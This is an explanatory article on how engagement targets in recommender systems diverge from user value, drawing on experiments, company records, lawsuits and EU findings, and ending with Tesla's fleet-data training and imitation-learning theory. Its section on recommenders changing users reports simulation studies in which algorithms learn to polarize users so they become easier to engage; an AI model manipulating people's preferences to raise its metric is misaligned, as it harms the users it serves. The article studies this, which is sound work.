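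After each item, the user's considered interest continues with probability *q*. While it lasts, an item is worth *v* on average, and viewing it costs *W*, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. The impulse keeps the user scrolling with probability *p*. The expected number of items per visit is

1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*),

and the expected net value to the user is

(*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*).

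The first term in each formula covers the items the user wants, and the second covers the scrolling that follows. With *v* = 1.5 and *W* = 1, the formulas give these results:

| Considered interest *q* | Impulse *p* | Items per visit | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9/10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 9/10 | 1/2 | 11 | 4 |
| 9/10 | 4/5 | 14 | 1 |
| 9/10 | 5/6 | 15 | 0 |
| 14/15 | 0 | 15 | 7.5 |

The last two rows have the same session length, although one user gains a lot from the visit and the other gains nothing. A platform that measures only session length can't tell them apart. If it keeps making its content more tempting, sessions lengthen until *p* passes 5/6. Then the user foresees a net loss and stops visiting, so engagement falls from its maximum to zero.

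Tempting content isn't always bad for the user in this model. Suppose that content which appeals more to the impulse is also more enjoyable, so that *v* = 1.5 + *p*, with *q* still 9/10. The user is then best off when *p* is about 0.68, with sessions of 12 items and a net value of 9.7. Maximizing session length raises *p* to about 0.93, which doubles the session to 24 items and reduces the net value to zero. Engagement and net value therefore rise together only until *p* reaches about 0.68.

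### Two metrics that pointed the wrong way

A ranking bug in a Bing experiment was a large, accidental test of the gap between engagement and user value. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that the bug gave users very poor results, yet queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. The bad results made people search again, and people clicked on more ads because the ads looked relevant by comparison. Bing's share of all queries and its revenue per search were both among the executives' long-term goals.

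Kohavi and colleagues expressed the number of queries in a month as the product of users, sessions per user and queries per session. For example, someone who visits Bing ten times a month and types two queries each time makes 20 queries. If the bug raises this to 2.2 queries per visit, the total rises to 22, but if the person also gets annoyed and comes back only nine times, it falls to 19.8. Because the short-term gain and the long-term loss come from different factors, Bing made sessions per user a key part of its criterion for judging experiments. It wanted queries per session to fall, provided that people still found what they were looking for.

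The new metric was closer to what Bing wanted but harder to use. For several of Bing's key metrics, running a test longer did not make the estimated percentage effect more precise. Most launches therefore still depended on short-run proxies such as the success rate, which is a better proxy than the number of queries.

At Google, the immediate revenue from showing more ads was misleading. Suppose extra ads raise clicks by 8% on the first day, which is all a short A/B test would measure. If users then learn to ignore ads over several months and become 12% less likely to click on any given one, total clicks end up about 5% lower than before the extra ads.

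Even a long A/B test cannot easily separate this learning from the immediate effect, because the immediate effect also changes with the season and with other updates. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes Google's solution. After showing two groups different ads for months, Google showed both groups the same ads. Any difference in how readily they clicked had to come from what they had seen earlier. To follow the learning as it happened, Google also drew a new random group each day, showed it the new version of the ads, and compared it with the group that had been seeing that version all along.

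In *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) found that users' willingness to click on ads moved gradually towards a new level, which was higher if the ads they had already seen or clicked were good and lower if those ads were poor. They measured an ad's quality by its relevance and by the page it led to.

This changed what Google optimized. The company built a model that predicts the long-term effect from short-term measures of quality, and used it to judge experiments. In 2011 it changed its ad-ranking formula to give more weight to users' satisfaction after a click. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and the business. The model is based on few data points because each one required a study of about three months, but several checks of the measurements gave sensible results.

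Bing and Google had a financial reason to fix these problems, because annoyed users would eventually search elsewhere or stop clicking. A company has less reason to correct a proxy when users are worse off but keep coming back.

### What social media feeds select

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared what Twitter's algorithm selected with what users said they wanted. In February 2023, the researchers collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each of 806 users and the ten newest from accounts that user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order. The table gives the difference between the algorithm's tweets and the newest ones, in standard deviations.

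| Rating | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the reader's or the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

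If ratings follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.24 puts the average tweet from the algorithm above about 59% of the newest tweets.

The last two rows matter most here. Twitter's own A/B tests had found that the algorithm increased the time people spent on the site. Users liked its choices slightly more overall, so engagement had some use as a guide. But they wanted the political tweets it selected less than the ones they would have seen without it. The study can't show that those tweets caused the extra time on the site, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

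It is less clear that such feeds change people's politics. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a feed that showed the newest posts first during the 2020 US election. Over three months, these users spent substantially less time on the platforms, but their attitudes did not change significantly, including their positions on issues and their dislike of the other party. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports another Facebook experiment, which substantially reduced how much people saw from sources that shared their politics. The researchers did not find that such sources were polarizing people.

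Removing an engagement target doesn't by itself make a feed better. Guess and colleagues found that the chronological feed contained less uncivil content on Facebook but more untrustworthy content on both Facebook and Instagram.

Milli and colleagues asked people how they felt immediately after reading each tweet, whereas Guess and colleagues asked about general attitudes after weeks or months. Both findings could be right if the immediate effects fade. Experiments on individual users also can't measure how an algorithm changes what everyone posts. If people have learned that anger gets attention, the posts in a chronological feed will be angry too.

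More targeted changes have had some effect. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) used a browser extension to rearrange the X feeds of 1,256 people in the summer of 2024. A language model identified posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. The feeds were left unchanged for three days. For the next week, the extension moved these posts down for some people and added more of them for others.

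People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each shift with about three years of long-term change in Americans' attitudes. The 95% confidence interval for the first estimate runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be tiny. In surveys inside the feed, the first group also reported about five points less anger and the second about five points more, but the survey after the experiment found no significant differences in emotion.

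Larger experiments followed in 2026. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* tested five alternative algorithms on 9,386 desktop users across three platforms at once, for six months around the 2024 US election. According to the organizers' announcement, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the algorithms achieved this. On Bluesky, where outsiders can build their own feeds, *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* tested an algorithm that gave people a more accurate idea of social norms without making the platform less enjoyable.

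These results make it doubtful that a less divisive feed has to be much less engaging, but they don't rule out a drop in engagement that would matter to a company. In Piccardi's experiment, people who saw fewer hostile posts reshared 0.46% of posts, compared with 0.74% in the control group, and liked 4.15%, compared with 4.96%. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the experiment had so few participants that only a large difference would have been, and platforms make launch decisions based on changes of less than 1%.

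### Do recommenders change people to make them easier to satisfy?

A recommender system may misjudge what people want. It may also learn to change what they want, because some people are easier to satisfy than others.

Suppose a user clicks on 5% of moderate political posts and 4% of angry ones, but would click on 8% of angry ones after seeing a hundred of them. An algorithm that maximizes only the next click will keep choosing moderate posts, but one that maximizes clicks over the long run will show the hundred angry posts, losing one click at first and then gaining three per hundred posts. It will make the user angrier because that produces more clicks, even if nobody programmed it to do so.

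*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Evans and Kasirzadeh, 2021) found this behaviour in a simulation. The algorithm learned to polarize simulated users early on and then recommend posts that suited their new views. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that this can happen even when the learner optimizes only for the next step. In its simulations, an outer process repeatedly copied the learners that performed best over a longer period, which favoured learners that changed their users. In principle, a company that keeps whichever version wins a month-long A/B test could favour such learners too.

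*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposed predicting how a new algorithm would change people's preferences and penalizing shifts outside a range the designers consider safe. The test also used simulated users. In all three papers, the researchers decided how the simulated users would respond to recommendations, so the results show that the incentive exists but not how strongly real people would respond.

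Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence from a real platform in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Among people who had used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations towards conservative positions. For example, 40.9% of those who switched held a negative view of Ukraine's president, compared with 33.4% of those who didn't.

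Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who had been using it, which agrees with the Facebook study. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was off, so a chronological feed would still show those activists' posts. This may also explain why the Facebook study found no effect.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the main result. The researchers could check the accounts of roughly 550 users who had either switched on the algorithm or served as controls for those who did. Of those who switched it on, 11.7% followed conservative accounts, compared with 8.0% of the controls, a difference of about ten people. Switching the algorithm on or off had no significant effect on party identification, dislike of the other party or wellbeing.

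Gauthier and colleagues therefore show that a feed can have lasting effects on its users, but not that it changed them to get more engagement later. Showing that would require evidence that the changed users were easier to engage, and that the algorithm favoured certain posts for this reason. None of these live experiments tested either claim. There is also some evidence against the popular story that YouTube leads people step by step to extreme videos. Milli and colleagues cite studies which found that viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites.

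### How well the remedies work

The most direct remedy is to ask people what they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by keeping the ten tweets each user most wanted to see from the roughly 20 they had rated. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply without this side effect. That version combined what users said they wanted with a judgment about what is good for society.

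Survey responses are also scarce, since few people answer surveys and nobody answers one about every post. A platform therefore has to predict the answers from behaviour. These predictions contain errors, and ranking by predicted satisfaction favours posts whose satisfaction is overestimated, just as ranking by clicks favours posts whose clicks overstate their value. Ranking by predicted satisfaction should still work better than ranking by clicks if its errors are smaller or less correlated with how tempting a post is.

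Return visits are easier to measure. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, users decide whether to visit based on their considered preferences, so a return shows that the user expects to benefit, but not by how much. A user with a net value of 1 comes back just as one with a net value of 5 does, so a platform could remove most of the benefit to users before its retention figures fell. If people return out of habit, a return visit doesn't reliably show even that they expect to benefit.

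Another remedy is to train the algorithm on longer-term results. Mladenov, Meshi and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments*, a paper from Google, studied this with a model of tempting "chocolate" and wholesome "kale". Each recommendation changes the user's accumulated experience *e*, which becomes 0.9*e* + 1 after kale and 0.9*e* − 1 after chocolate. Satisfaction is

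*s* = 1/(1 + exp(−0.25*e*)),

which always lies between 0 and 1. Engagement averages 8*s* for chocolate and 2*s* for kale.

Chocolate therefore gets four times as much engagement at any given moment. But a user who receives only chocolate ends up with *s* at about 0.08 and engagement at 0.6 per item. Showing only kale gives 1.8, and repeating a cycle of two kales and one chocolate gives about 2.9. An algorithm that looks only at the next response will choose chocolate every time and end up with about a fifth of the engagement it could have had.

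Looking further ahead is difficult in practice, because one recommendation barely changes satisfaction and the platform can't observe satisfaction directly. Mladenov and colleagues note that on real services the effects can develop over 10,000 to 100,000 interactions. When they added noise to the estimate of satisfaction, the learned long-term values of chocolate and kale became almost indistinguishable over most of the range, and the resulting policies were very poor.

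The solution was to make the algorithm repeat each choice several times before it could switch. Five kales in a row have a larger effect than one, so the difference is easier to detect. This nearly doubled performance in some simulations. A penalty for switching helped less, and too large a penalty made things worse. Repeating choices works only if satisfaction changes slowly, since the algorithm can't react while it is committed to a choice.

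The tests used simulated users, but the slow changes the model assumes also occur in real users. Google measured them for ads, and Mladenov and colleagues cite a YouTube study in which more varied recommendations changed engagement gradually and persistently. Spotify's podcast tests show that a longer horizon can also improve results in a live product.

A longer horizon corrects impatience, but the chocolate and kale model assumes that satisfied users engage more in the long run. If dependence or anger also keeps people engaged, an algorithm that plans further ahead has more opportunity to cultivate either one. Longer horizons are therefore safest when combined with a measure of value that doesn't come from engagement, such as surveys, even if the company can collect it from only a small sample of users.

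## Company records of engagement targets that misfired

Experiments can show that an engagement target selects things people don't want, but they seldom show why a company chose that target or what its staff knew about the results. Company statements, leaked memos and court cases provide some of this information, usually from people with a reason to give a one-sided account.

### YouTube: clicks, watch time, surveys

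In early 2011 YouTube's recommendation team prioritized video views above everything else. According to Business Insider, engineers applied machine learning to the recommendations to maximize clicks, and views surged. When they then looked at how people were using the site, they found users hopping quickly from one video to the next instead of finishing long ones.

Cristos Goodrow, who ran the team, gave an example in YouTube's 2021 post *On YouTube's recommendation system*. A tennis fan looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match clicks on a video that seems to have them, but it shows a person in a bedroom talking about the match. The next recommendation is another fan talking. If the viewer needs five clicks to reach the real footage, that is five successes under a click target, compared with one if the viewer had found it immediately. Bing's ranking bug raised the number of searches in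 the same way.

YouTube announced the switch from clicks to time watched in March 2012. In *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos*, it compared the old method to recommending a TV show because many people had briefly flipped to the channel. It later admitted in *Why We Focus on Watch Time* that designing for views had rewarded videos that were good at attracting clicks, and it mentioned thumbnails showing cleavage.

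Views fell by 20% immediately, but YouTube kept the change. If total viewing time had stayed the same, the average view would have become 25% longer. The drop shows how often the two targets conflicted, although it doesn't prove that viewers were better off.

Watch time was also a flawed target, because people spend hours on videos they later regret. So YouTube began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and it counts only time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime". A model predicts ratings for viewers who don't answer. YouTube checks the predictions against real answers kept out of the training data, but it can't tell from this whether people who ignore surveys would rate videos differently from those who answer.

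Surveys can also favor videos that YouTube doesn't want to recommend. Goodrow gave the example of a video claiming that the Earth is flat, which may leave someone very satisfied. The company therefore overrides its engagement and satisfaction measures for some content. Human evaluators grade videos and channels using published guidelines, and software extends their judgments to the whole site. YouTube began demoting sensational tabloid videos in 2015 and "borderline" content in 2019. Borderline content, such as conspiracy theories about the moon landing, comes close to breaking the site's rules but doesn't break them.

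In the United States, the demotion cut viewing time for borderline videos recommended from channels people didn't subscribe to by 70%, which mainly shows how much control YouTube had over what it recommended. Demoting tabloid videos raised watch time by 0.5% over two and a half months, compared with leaving them alone. A recommender built largely around watch time had apparently been choosing videos that reduced it, as the chocolate and kale model would predict for a system that optimizes only for the short term. But YouTube gave no details of the test, and Goodrow was defending a system he had spent a decade building.

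Bergen's (2019) Bloomberg article, *YouTube Executives Ignored Warnings, Letting Toxic Videos Run Rampant*, gives a less flattering account. It draws on interviews with current and former staff, who described executives putting engagement ahead of warnings about false and extreme videos. That month, Fortune (2019) reported that YouTube was developing another measure, "quality watch time", but had not settled how it would work. Such metrics also affected staff pay, so a poor target could misdirect employees as well as software.

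YouTube now lists "long-term viewer satisfaction" among its algorithm's goals. Satisfaction is closer than clicks to what viewers care about, but it is much harder for an outsider to check.

### Facebook's points for comments and anger

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that the goal of Facebook's feed would change from helping people find relevant content to helping them have "meaningful social interactions", especially with friends and family. He expected people to spend less time on the site but to get more out of it.

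Facebook staff also hoped the new target would reverse a decline in comments and other interactions during 2017, which had worried the company. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reported this less public motive in The Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead*, drawing on internal documents that former employee Frances Haugen had copied.

The new formula gave one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a substantial comment. It also adjusted the points for how closely the people were connected. Suppose a user has a 40% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and almost no chance of commenting. Before the adjustment, the photo's expected score is about 0.4. A political post with a 5% chance of a like, a 4% chance of an angry reaction and a 2% chance of a substantial comment scores 0.05 + 0.20 + 0.60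 = 0.85. The political post ranks higher even though 98% of such users would not write a substantial comment on it.

In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, emailed Facebook to complain that the most divisive posts were doing best, which encouraged publishers to make more of them. Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints from European political parties. One Polish party said the algorithm had led it to shift from an even mix of positive and negative posts to 80% negative. Facebook's data scientists also found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

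In the spring of 2020 Facebook removed a boost for posts likely to be reshared through long chains of users, but only on civic and health topics. According to an internal memo from that April, Zuckerberg was unwilling to extend the change widely if it meant a material loss of "meaningful social interactions", the new metric the company had introduced to improve what people got from the site. In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

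The weighting of the angry emoji took almost as long to fix. Merrill and Oremus (2021) reported in The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* that Facebook made each emoji reaction worth five likes in 2017. An employee soon warned that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. The company reduced the value to four likes in 2018. Its data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or toxic content. In September 2020 Facebook cut the weight of anger to zero. Users then saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and their activity on the site did not fall.

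In the example above, setting anger to zero lowers the political post's score only from 0.85 to 0.65, which is still well above the holiday photo's. Most of the political post's score comes from the chance of a comment, and the formula counts angry and friendly comments equally.

Facebook disputed this account. Lars Backstrom, a vice-president of engineering, told the Journal that people will find ways to exploit any optimization, which was why the company had a team to deal with it. Zuckerberg said it was illogical to think Facebook would promote anger for profit, because advertisers don't want their ads beside angry content. He also accused the press of using leaked documents selectively.

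The complaint about selection has some merit. Haugen had worked on a team whose job was to find harm, so the files probably contain more about failures than successes. It is also hard to tell how much of the anger came from the algorithm, because politics in many countries was becoming more hostile anyway. The Polish party's account of its own motives is useful, but parties may prefer blaming Facebook to admitting that they chose to attack their opponents. The effect of removing the anger weight is stronger evidence, because it resulted from changing one part of the formula.

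### What US courts have and have not decided

Lawsuits have since turned from what feeds promote to how they affect young users. Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) covers the first major verdicts, in New Mexico on 24 March 2026 and in Los Angeles the next day. The Los Angeles jury found that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and Google's YouTube had harmed a young woman's health by designing their services to be addictive, and it awarded $6 million. In June a judge refused to overturn the verdict, as MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reported. Both companies have appealed, according to NewsRadio WFLA's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026).

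That verdict concerns one person and the design of the services as a whole. It can't show how much of the harm came from ranking that had learned from users' behaviour and how much came from features such as endless scrolling, which would work with any ranking.

A much larger case went to federal trial in Oakland on 18 August. A lawyer for more than two dozen states alleged that Meta had hidden what it knew about harm to children's mental health and put profit first. Law360's *'Profits Won'* reported that Meta called its safety practices best-in-class. Eight days later, before a verdict, Meta agreed to settle the claims of 47 states and add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram. The settlement could cost Meta up to $16.8 billion, according to court records cited in *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B* (Clausen and Fernandez, 2026).

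The size of the payment suggests that Meta saw a serious risk of losing, but the settlement doesn't establish that the allegations were true. It also stopped evidence from coming out. Zuckerberg had been expected to testify, according to the Associated Press's *Meta reaches $17B settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026).

A second test case in Los Angeles also ended in settlements. The plaintiffs alleged that features such as endless scrolling had kept them hooked and harmed their mental health. Meta settled on 30 October, during jury selection, and Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reported that Snap, the company behind Snapchat, settled three days later. Meta still faces other lawsuits, as ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026) noted after the August settlement.

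### The European Commission's preliminary findings

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires the largest ones to assess the risks their design creates and take effective measures against them. Regulators don't have to prove that an app harmed a particular person. The European Commission has used the law against TikTok and Meta, but the Commission's findings on addictive design and recommendations are preliminary. The companies can examine the evidence and reply before the Commission decides whether to fine them.

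On 6 February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found TikTok's design addictive, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalized recommendations. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) says the company's risk assessment disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors use the app at night and how often people open it. These are also measures of engagement, so a growth team can count an increase as success when it may be a sign of compulsive use.

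Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless". A fine could reach 6% of the global turnover of TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, or about $11 billion based on the $186 billion in revenue that ByteDance reportedly hoped for in 2025.

On 10 July, the European Commission issued preliminary findings against Meta as well. It wants Meta to switch off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and make its recommender "less engagement-oriented" (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026). This comes close to regulating the engagement target itself but does not specify what the recommender should optimize instead. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis contestable.

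The newest case, announced on 6 November, is the most relevant to learning from use. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes a feed that recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, even if the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. The sequence can be harmful even if no single video breaks TikTok's rules.

TikTok had acknowledged this risk in its 2025 assessment. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, explains that the company's main safeguard is software that avoids showing many similar videos in a row. But TikTok cited its removals of videos that broke its rules as evidence that the remaining risk was only medium. The safeguard applies to videos that TikTok allows, such as those about loneliness, so removals can't show whether it works.

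### Who noticed, and how long correction took

| Problem | Who raised it | Correction | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube: clicks rewarded misleading videos | Recommendation team, 2011 | Watch time, 2012 | About a year |
| YouTube: tabloid videos on homepages | YouTube, 2015 | Demotion from 2015 | Apparently under a year |
| YouTube: borderline videos | Staff and outside critics, by 2019 | Demotion from 2019 | Start unclear |
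| Facebook: extra weight for anger | Staff, 2017 | Weight cut to zero, September 2020 | About three years |
| Facebook: rewards for divisive political posts | Publishers, parties and researchers, from 2018 | Wider tests of lower weights, August 2021 | Almost three years, and only partial |
| TikTok: repeated harmful themes | TikTok's 2025 assessment, then the Commission | Disputed | Unresolved |

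Employees were often among the first to notice a problem with a target, usually by looking at other evidence. Most of the delay came between noticing the problem and getting permission to fix it. YouTube's team could see the problem with using clicks as a target and had the authority to change it, while Facebook's data scientists had to persuade executives who were also responsible for engagement.

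The engagement lost to a correction only partly explains how quickly each company made it. YouTube gave up a fifth of its views within about a year of recognizing the problem, while Facebook waited about three years to make a change to the anger weight that turned out not to reduce activity. Executives had to decide before they knew how a change would affect engagement, though Facebook could have found out sooner by running its test earlier.

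Still, the difference between the companies may be smaller than it looks, because YouTube's timeline comes mainly from the person who made the change and Facebook's from a whistleblower's files. YouTube probably took much longer to correct the watch-time problem than the click problem. It introduced limits on borderline videos seven years after adopting watch time, and Bergen's interviews suggest that staff had been raising concerns for much of that time.

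Outside authorities have been slower. The Commission opened its case on Meta's design in May 2024 and took more than two years to reach a preliminary finding. Safety regulators had an easier task with Tesla's rolling stops, the subject of a 2022 recall, because driving through a stop sign breaks a clear rule. No comparable rule limits how many similar videos a platform can show in a row. TikTok sets its own limit, but Isola found that the company's assessment doesn't state it.

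## How a driving fleet's data is turned into a better driver

A news site can learn something from almost every visit, but most of what a car records is of little use for training. In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Elluswamy (2025), who leads Tesla's AI team, put the fleet's supply at 500 years of driving, more than Tesla could ever store, and said that a random sample would be mostly boring highway driving. The team therefore has to find the few seconds that are useful for training the software.

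### The data engine

Andrej Karpathy, who ran Tesla's AI work at the time, called the company's method the data engine. InsideEVs reported that in 2019 he described it as a loop: build a dataset, train a network, deploy it, add its errors to the dataset and repeat.

According to a 2021 talk, Tesla was removing the radar from its cars, so they had to estimate other vehicles' distance and speed using cameras alone. The team trained a network on an initial dataset and sent it to customers' cars in shadow mode, in which a network processes live video but cannot steer or brake. TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don't need lidar* (2021) reports that Tesla compared the network's output with the older network's output, the radar readings and the driver's behaviour.

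Shadow mode is a good test of predictions. If the network expects a car in the next lane to cut in, the recording shows whether it did so a few seconds later. Shadow mode is a weaker test of driving decisions, because the recording shows only what happened after the human driver's choice, just as a log of news clicks shows only how readers responded to the articles they were shown.

Tesla chose which moments to save using triggers, small programs in the car that each looked for a particular condition. Some caught disagreements, such as a camera and the radar giving different distances. Others caught scenes that engineers expected to be hard, such as tunnel entrances or cars with objects on the roof. Engineers spent four months developing 221 hand-written triggers, according to Dynamically Typed's *Karpathy on Tesla Autopilot at CVPR '21*.

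Tesla then labelled the clips with networks that were too slow to run in a car but could process a whole clip at once. If a passing truck hides a pedestrian for two seconds, the software in the car has to estimate where the pedestrian is, while the labelling software can also use later frames, in which the pedestrian has reappeared, to fill in the gap. People checked and corrected the labels. Engineers turned wrong predictions into tests for later versions, added similar clips to the dataset, retrained the car's network and sent it out again in shadow mode.

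Tesla went through this loop seven times. The final dataset took up 1.5 petabytes and had one million ten-second clips with six billion labelled objects, or about 6,000 per clip. The clips total about 2,800 hours of driving. A thousand cars drive that much in under three hours, so Tesla left nearly all of the fleet's driving out of the dataset.

### A search for hidden stop signs

*Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign* recounts an example Karpathy gave in 2020. Tesla's software had trouble with stop signs partly covered by leaves. For instance, the box it drew around such a sign flickered. Engineers trained a detector on the examples they already had and sent it to the fleet to collect similar images. They got tens of thousands, which they used to improve the main network.

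Such a detector doesn't have to be very good. Suppose one image in 10,000 shows a half-hidden stop sign, and the detector finds half of these but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other images. From ten million images, it would return 500 real examples and about 10,000 false alarms. Someone would have to sort through about 10,500 images to find the 500, but 10,500 images chosen at random would contain only about one real example.

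The detector will probably miss the signs that look least like its training examples, so the search is worth repeating with a better detector. The detector also finds only what someone thought to look for. In 2021, an audience member asked whether Tesla could automate the triggers. Karpathy doubted it, because a person has to realize that something like entering a tunnel is a challenge.

Sometimes it was obvious what data the network needed. pharath's transcript *Tesla AI day 2021* describes a truck dropping so much snow in front of a Tesla that the network lost track of the vehicle ahead. Tesla collected similar clips from the fleet and labelled 10,000 of them within a week, which would have taken people several months. It did the same for about 200 other conditions.

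By 2025, Tesla was also selecting clips by comparing what its model predicted with what happened, so nobody had to specify in advance what kind of scene to look for. The cars still do not retrain themselves. As in 2015, they improve only when the company releases an update.

### From written rules to copied driving

The 2021 data engine improved perception, meaning the software's picture of the lanes, vehicles and people around the car. The software still relied on hand-written rules for much of its decision-making about how to drive. Tesla replaced those rules in version 12 of Full Self-Driving, its driver-assistance software, which it trained on video from its cars to mimic human drivers. Musk demonstrated this version in August 2023. Kothari (2023), in *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive*, reported Musk's statement that version 11 had over 300,000 lines of C++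 code and version 12 had basically none of that.

Engineers call this design end-to-end because a single network takes in the camera images and produces the steering and acceleration. Elluswamy defends it with the example of a large puddle that a car can avoid only by entering the oncoming lane. People can see at once that the road is clear and drive around the puddle, but it is hard to write a rule that weighs a splash against the risk of using the wrong lane. Separate modules can also lose information. If the perception module outputs "no pedestrian" without indicating that its confidence is only 70%, the planning module may not slow the car down.

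The new design also made ordinary driving more useful as data. Training a perception network requires labels for the objects in each clip, but a network that imitates drivers can use the drivers' steering and braking as labels. These labels are only as good as the drivers. Musk said that large amounts of mediocre data do not improve driving, and a network trained on drivers who roll through stop signs will learn to do the same.

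The network can also learn the wrong lesson from good drivers. In Elluswamy's illustration, half a minute of video and other sensor data amounts to about two billion tokens, the small pieces into which a model divides its input, and the network has to reduce them to two numbers. With so many inputs, some will match the drivers' actions only by coincidence. If drivers in the training data often braked when branches were moving, the network might learn to brake for moving branches. More varied data helps because it includes cases where branches move and drivers don't brake.

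### Why small errors grow

Recordings of competent drivers mostly show cars in the middle of their lanes, so they contain few examples of what to do when two wheels are over the line. If a network trained on these recordings lets the car drift slightly, it enters a situation it has seen less often and is more likely to make another mistake.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how bad this can get. Suppose the learner makes a wrong decision with probability ε in the situations the expert meets, a trip has *T* decisions, and each decision costs between 0 and 1. The learner's expected cost then exceeds the expert's by at most

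*T*²ε.

The square appears because a mistake at step *t* can ruin all the *T* − *t* decisions that follow. Adding up ε(*T* − *t*) over the trip gives about ε*T*²/2. With 1,000 decisions and an error rate of one in 10,000, a learner that recovered at once from every mistake would average 0.1 mistakes per trip, while one that never recovered would average about 48. Doubling the trip length would double the first number but nearly quadruple the second.

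Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, that collects the missing examples. The expert drives first and the learner trains on the recording. Then the learner drives, and the expert supplies the right action for every situation it gets into. The algorithm adds these examples to the earlier ones, retrains the learner on everything and repeats. After a few rounds, the data includes the learner's typical mistakes and how to recover from them.

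For a learner with error rate ε in the situations it creates for itself, the extra cost is at most *uT*ε, where *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If *u* is 5, the extra cost in the example is at most 0.5 per trip instead of 48, and it grows in proportion to the length of the trip. This depends on mistakes being reversible. An expert can correct a drift within the lane but not a drive off a bridge, and if one mistake can ruin the rest of the trip, *u* is as large as *T* and the bound again grows with the square of the trip's length. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) adds that DAgger's bounds assume the learner can achieve a low error rate in the situations it visits, which a finite amount of data doesn't guarantee.

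Later work suggests that plain imitation is often better than the worst case implies. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proved that its loss can also grow linearly if the policy is trained with log loss, a standard objective. Suppose a candidate policy would depart from the expert at some point on 1% of trips. The chance that none of 1,000 recorded trips would reveal this is about one in 23,000, however long the trips are. The policies that still match the recorded trips depart from the expert on few trips, and each departure can ruin at most one trip, so the expected loss grows with *T* instead of *T*².

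Foster and colleagues also showed that live corrections can't improve on this linear result without further assumptions. But the result requires an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, and a set of candidate policies that includes the expert's own. Human drivers' choices vary, and they may react to things the cameras don't record. When an expert's choices vary, the amount of data needed can still grow with the square of the trip length.

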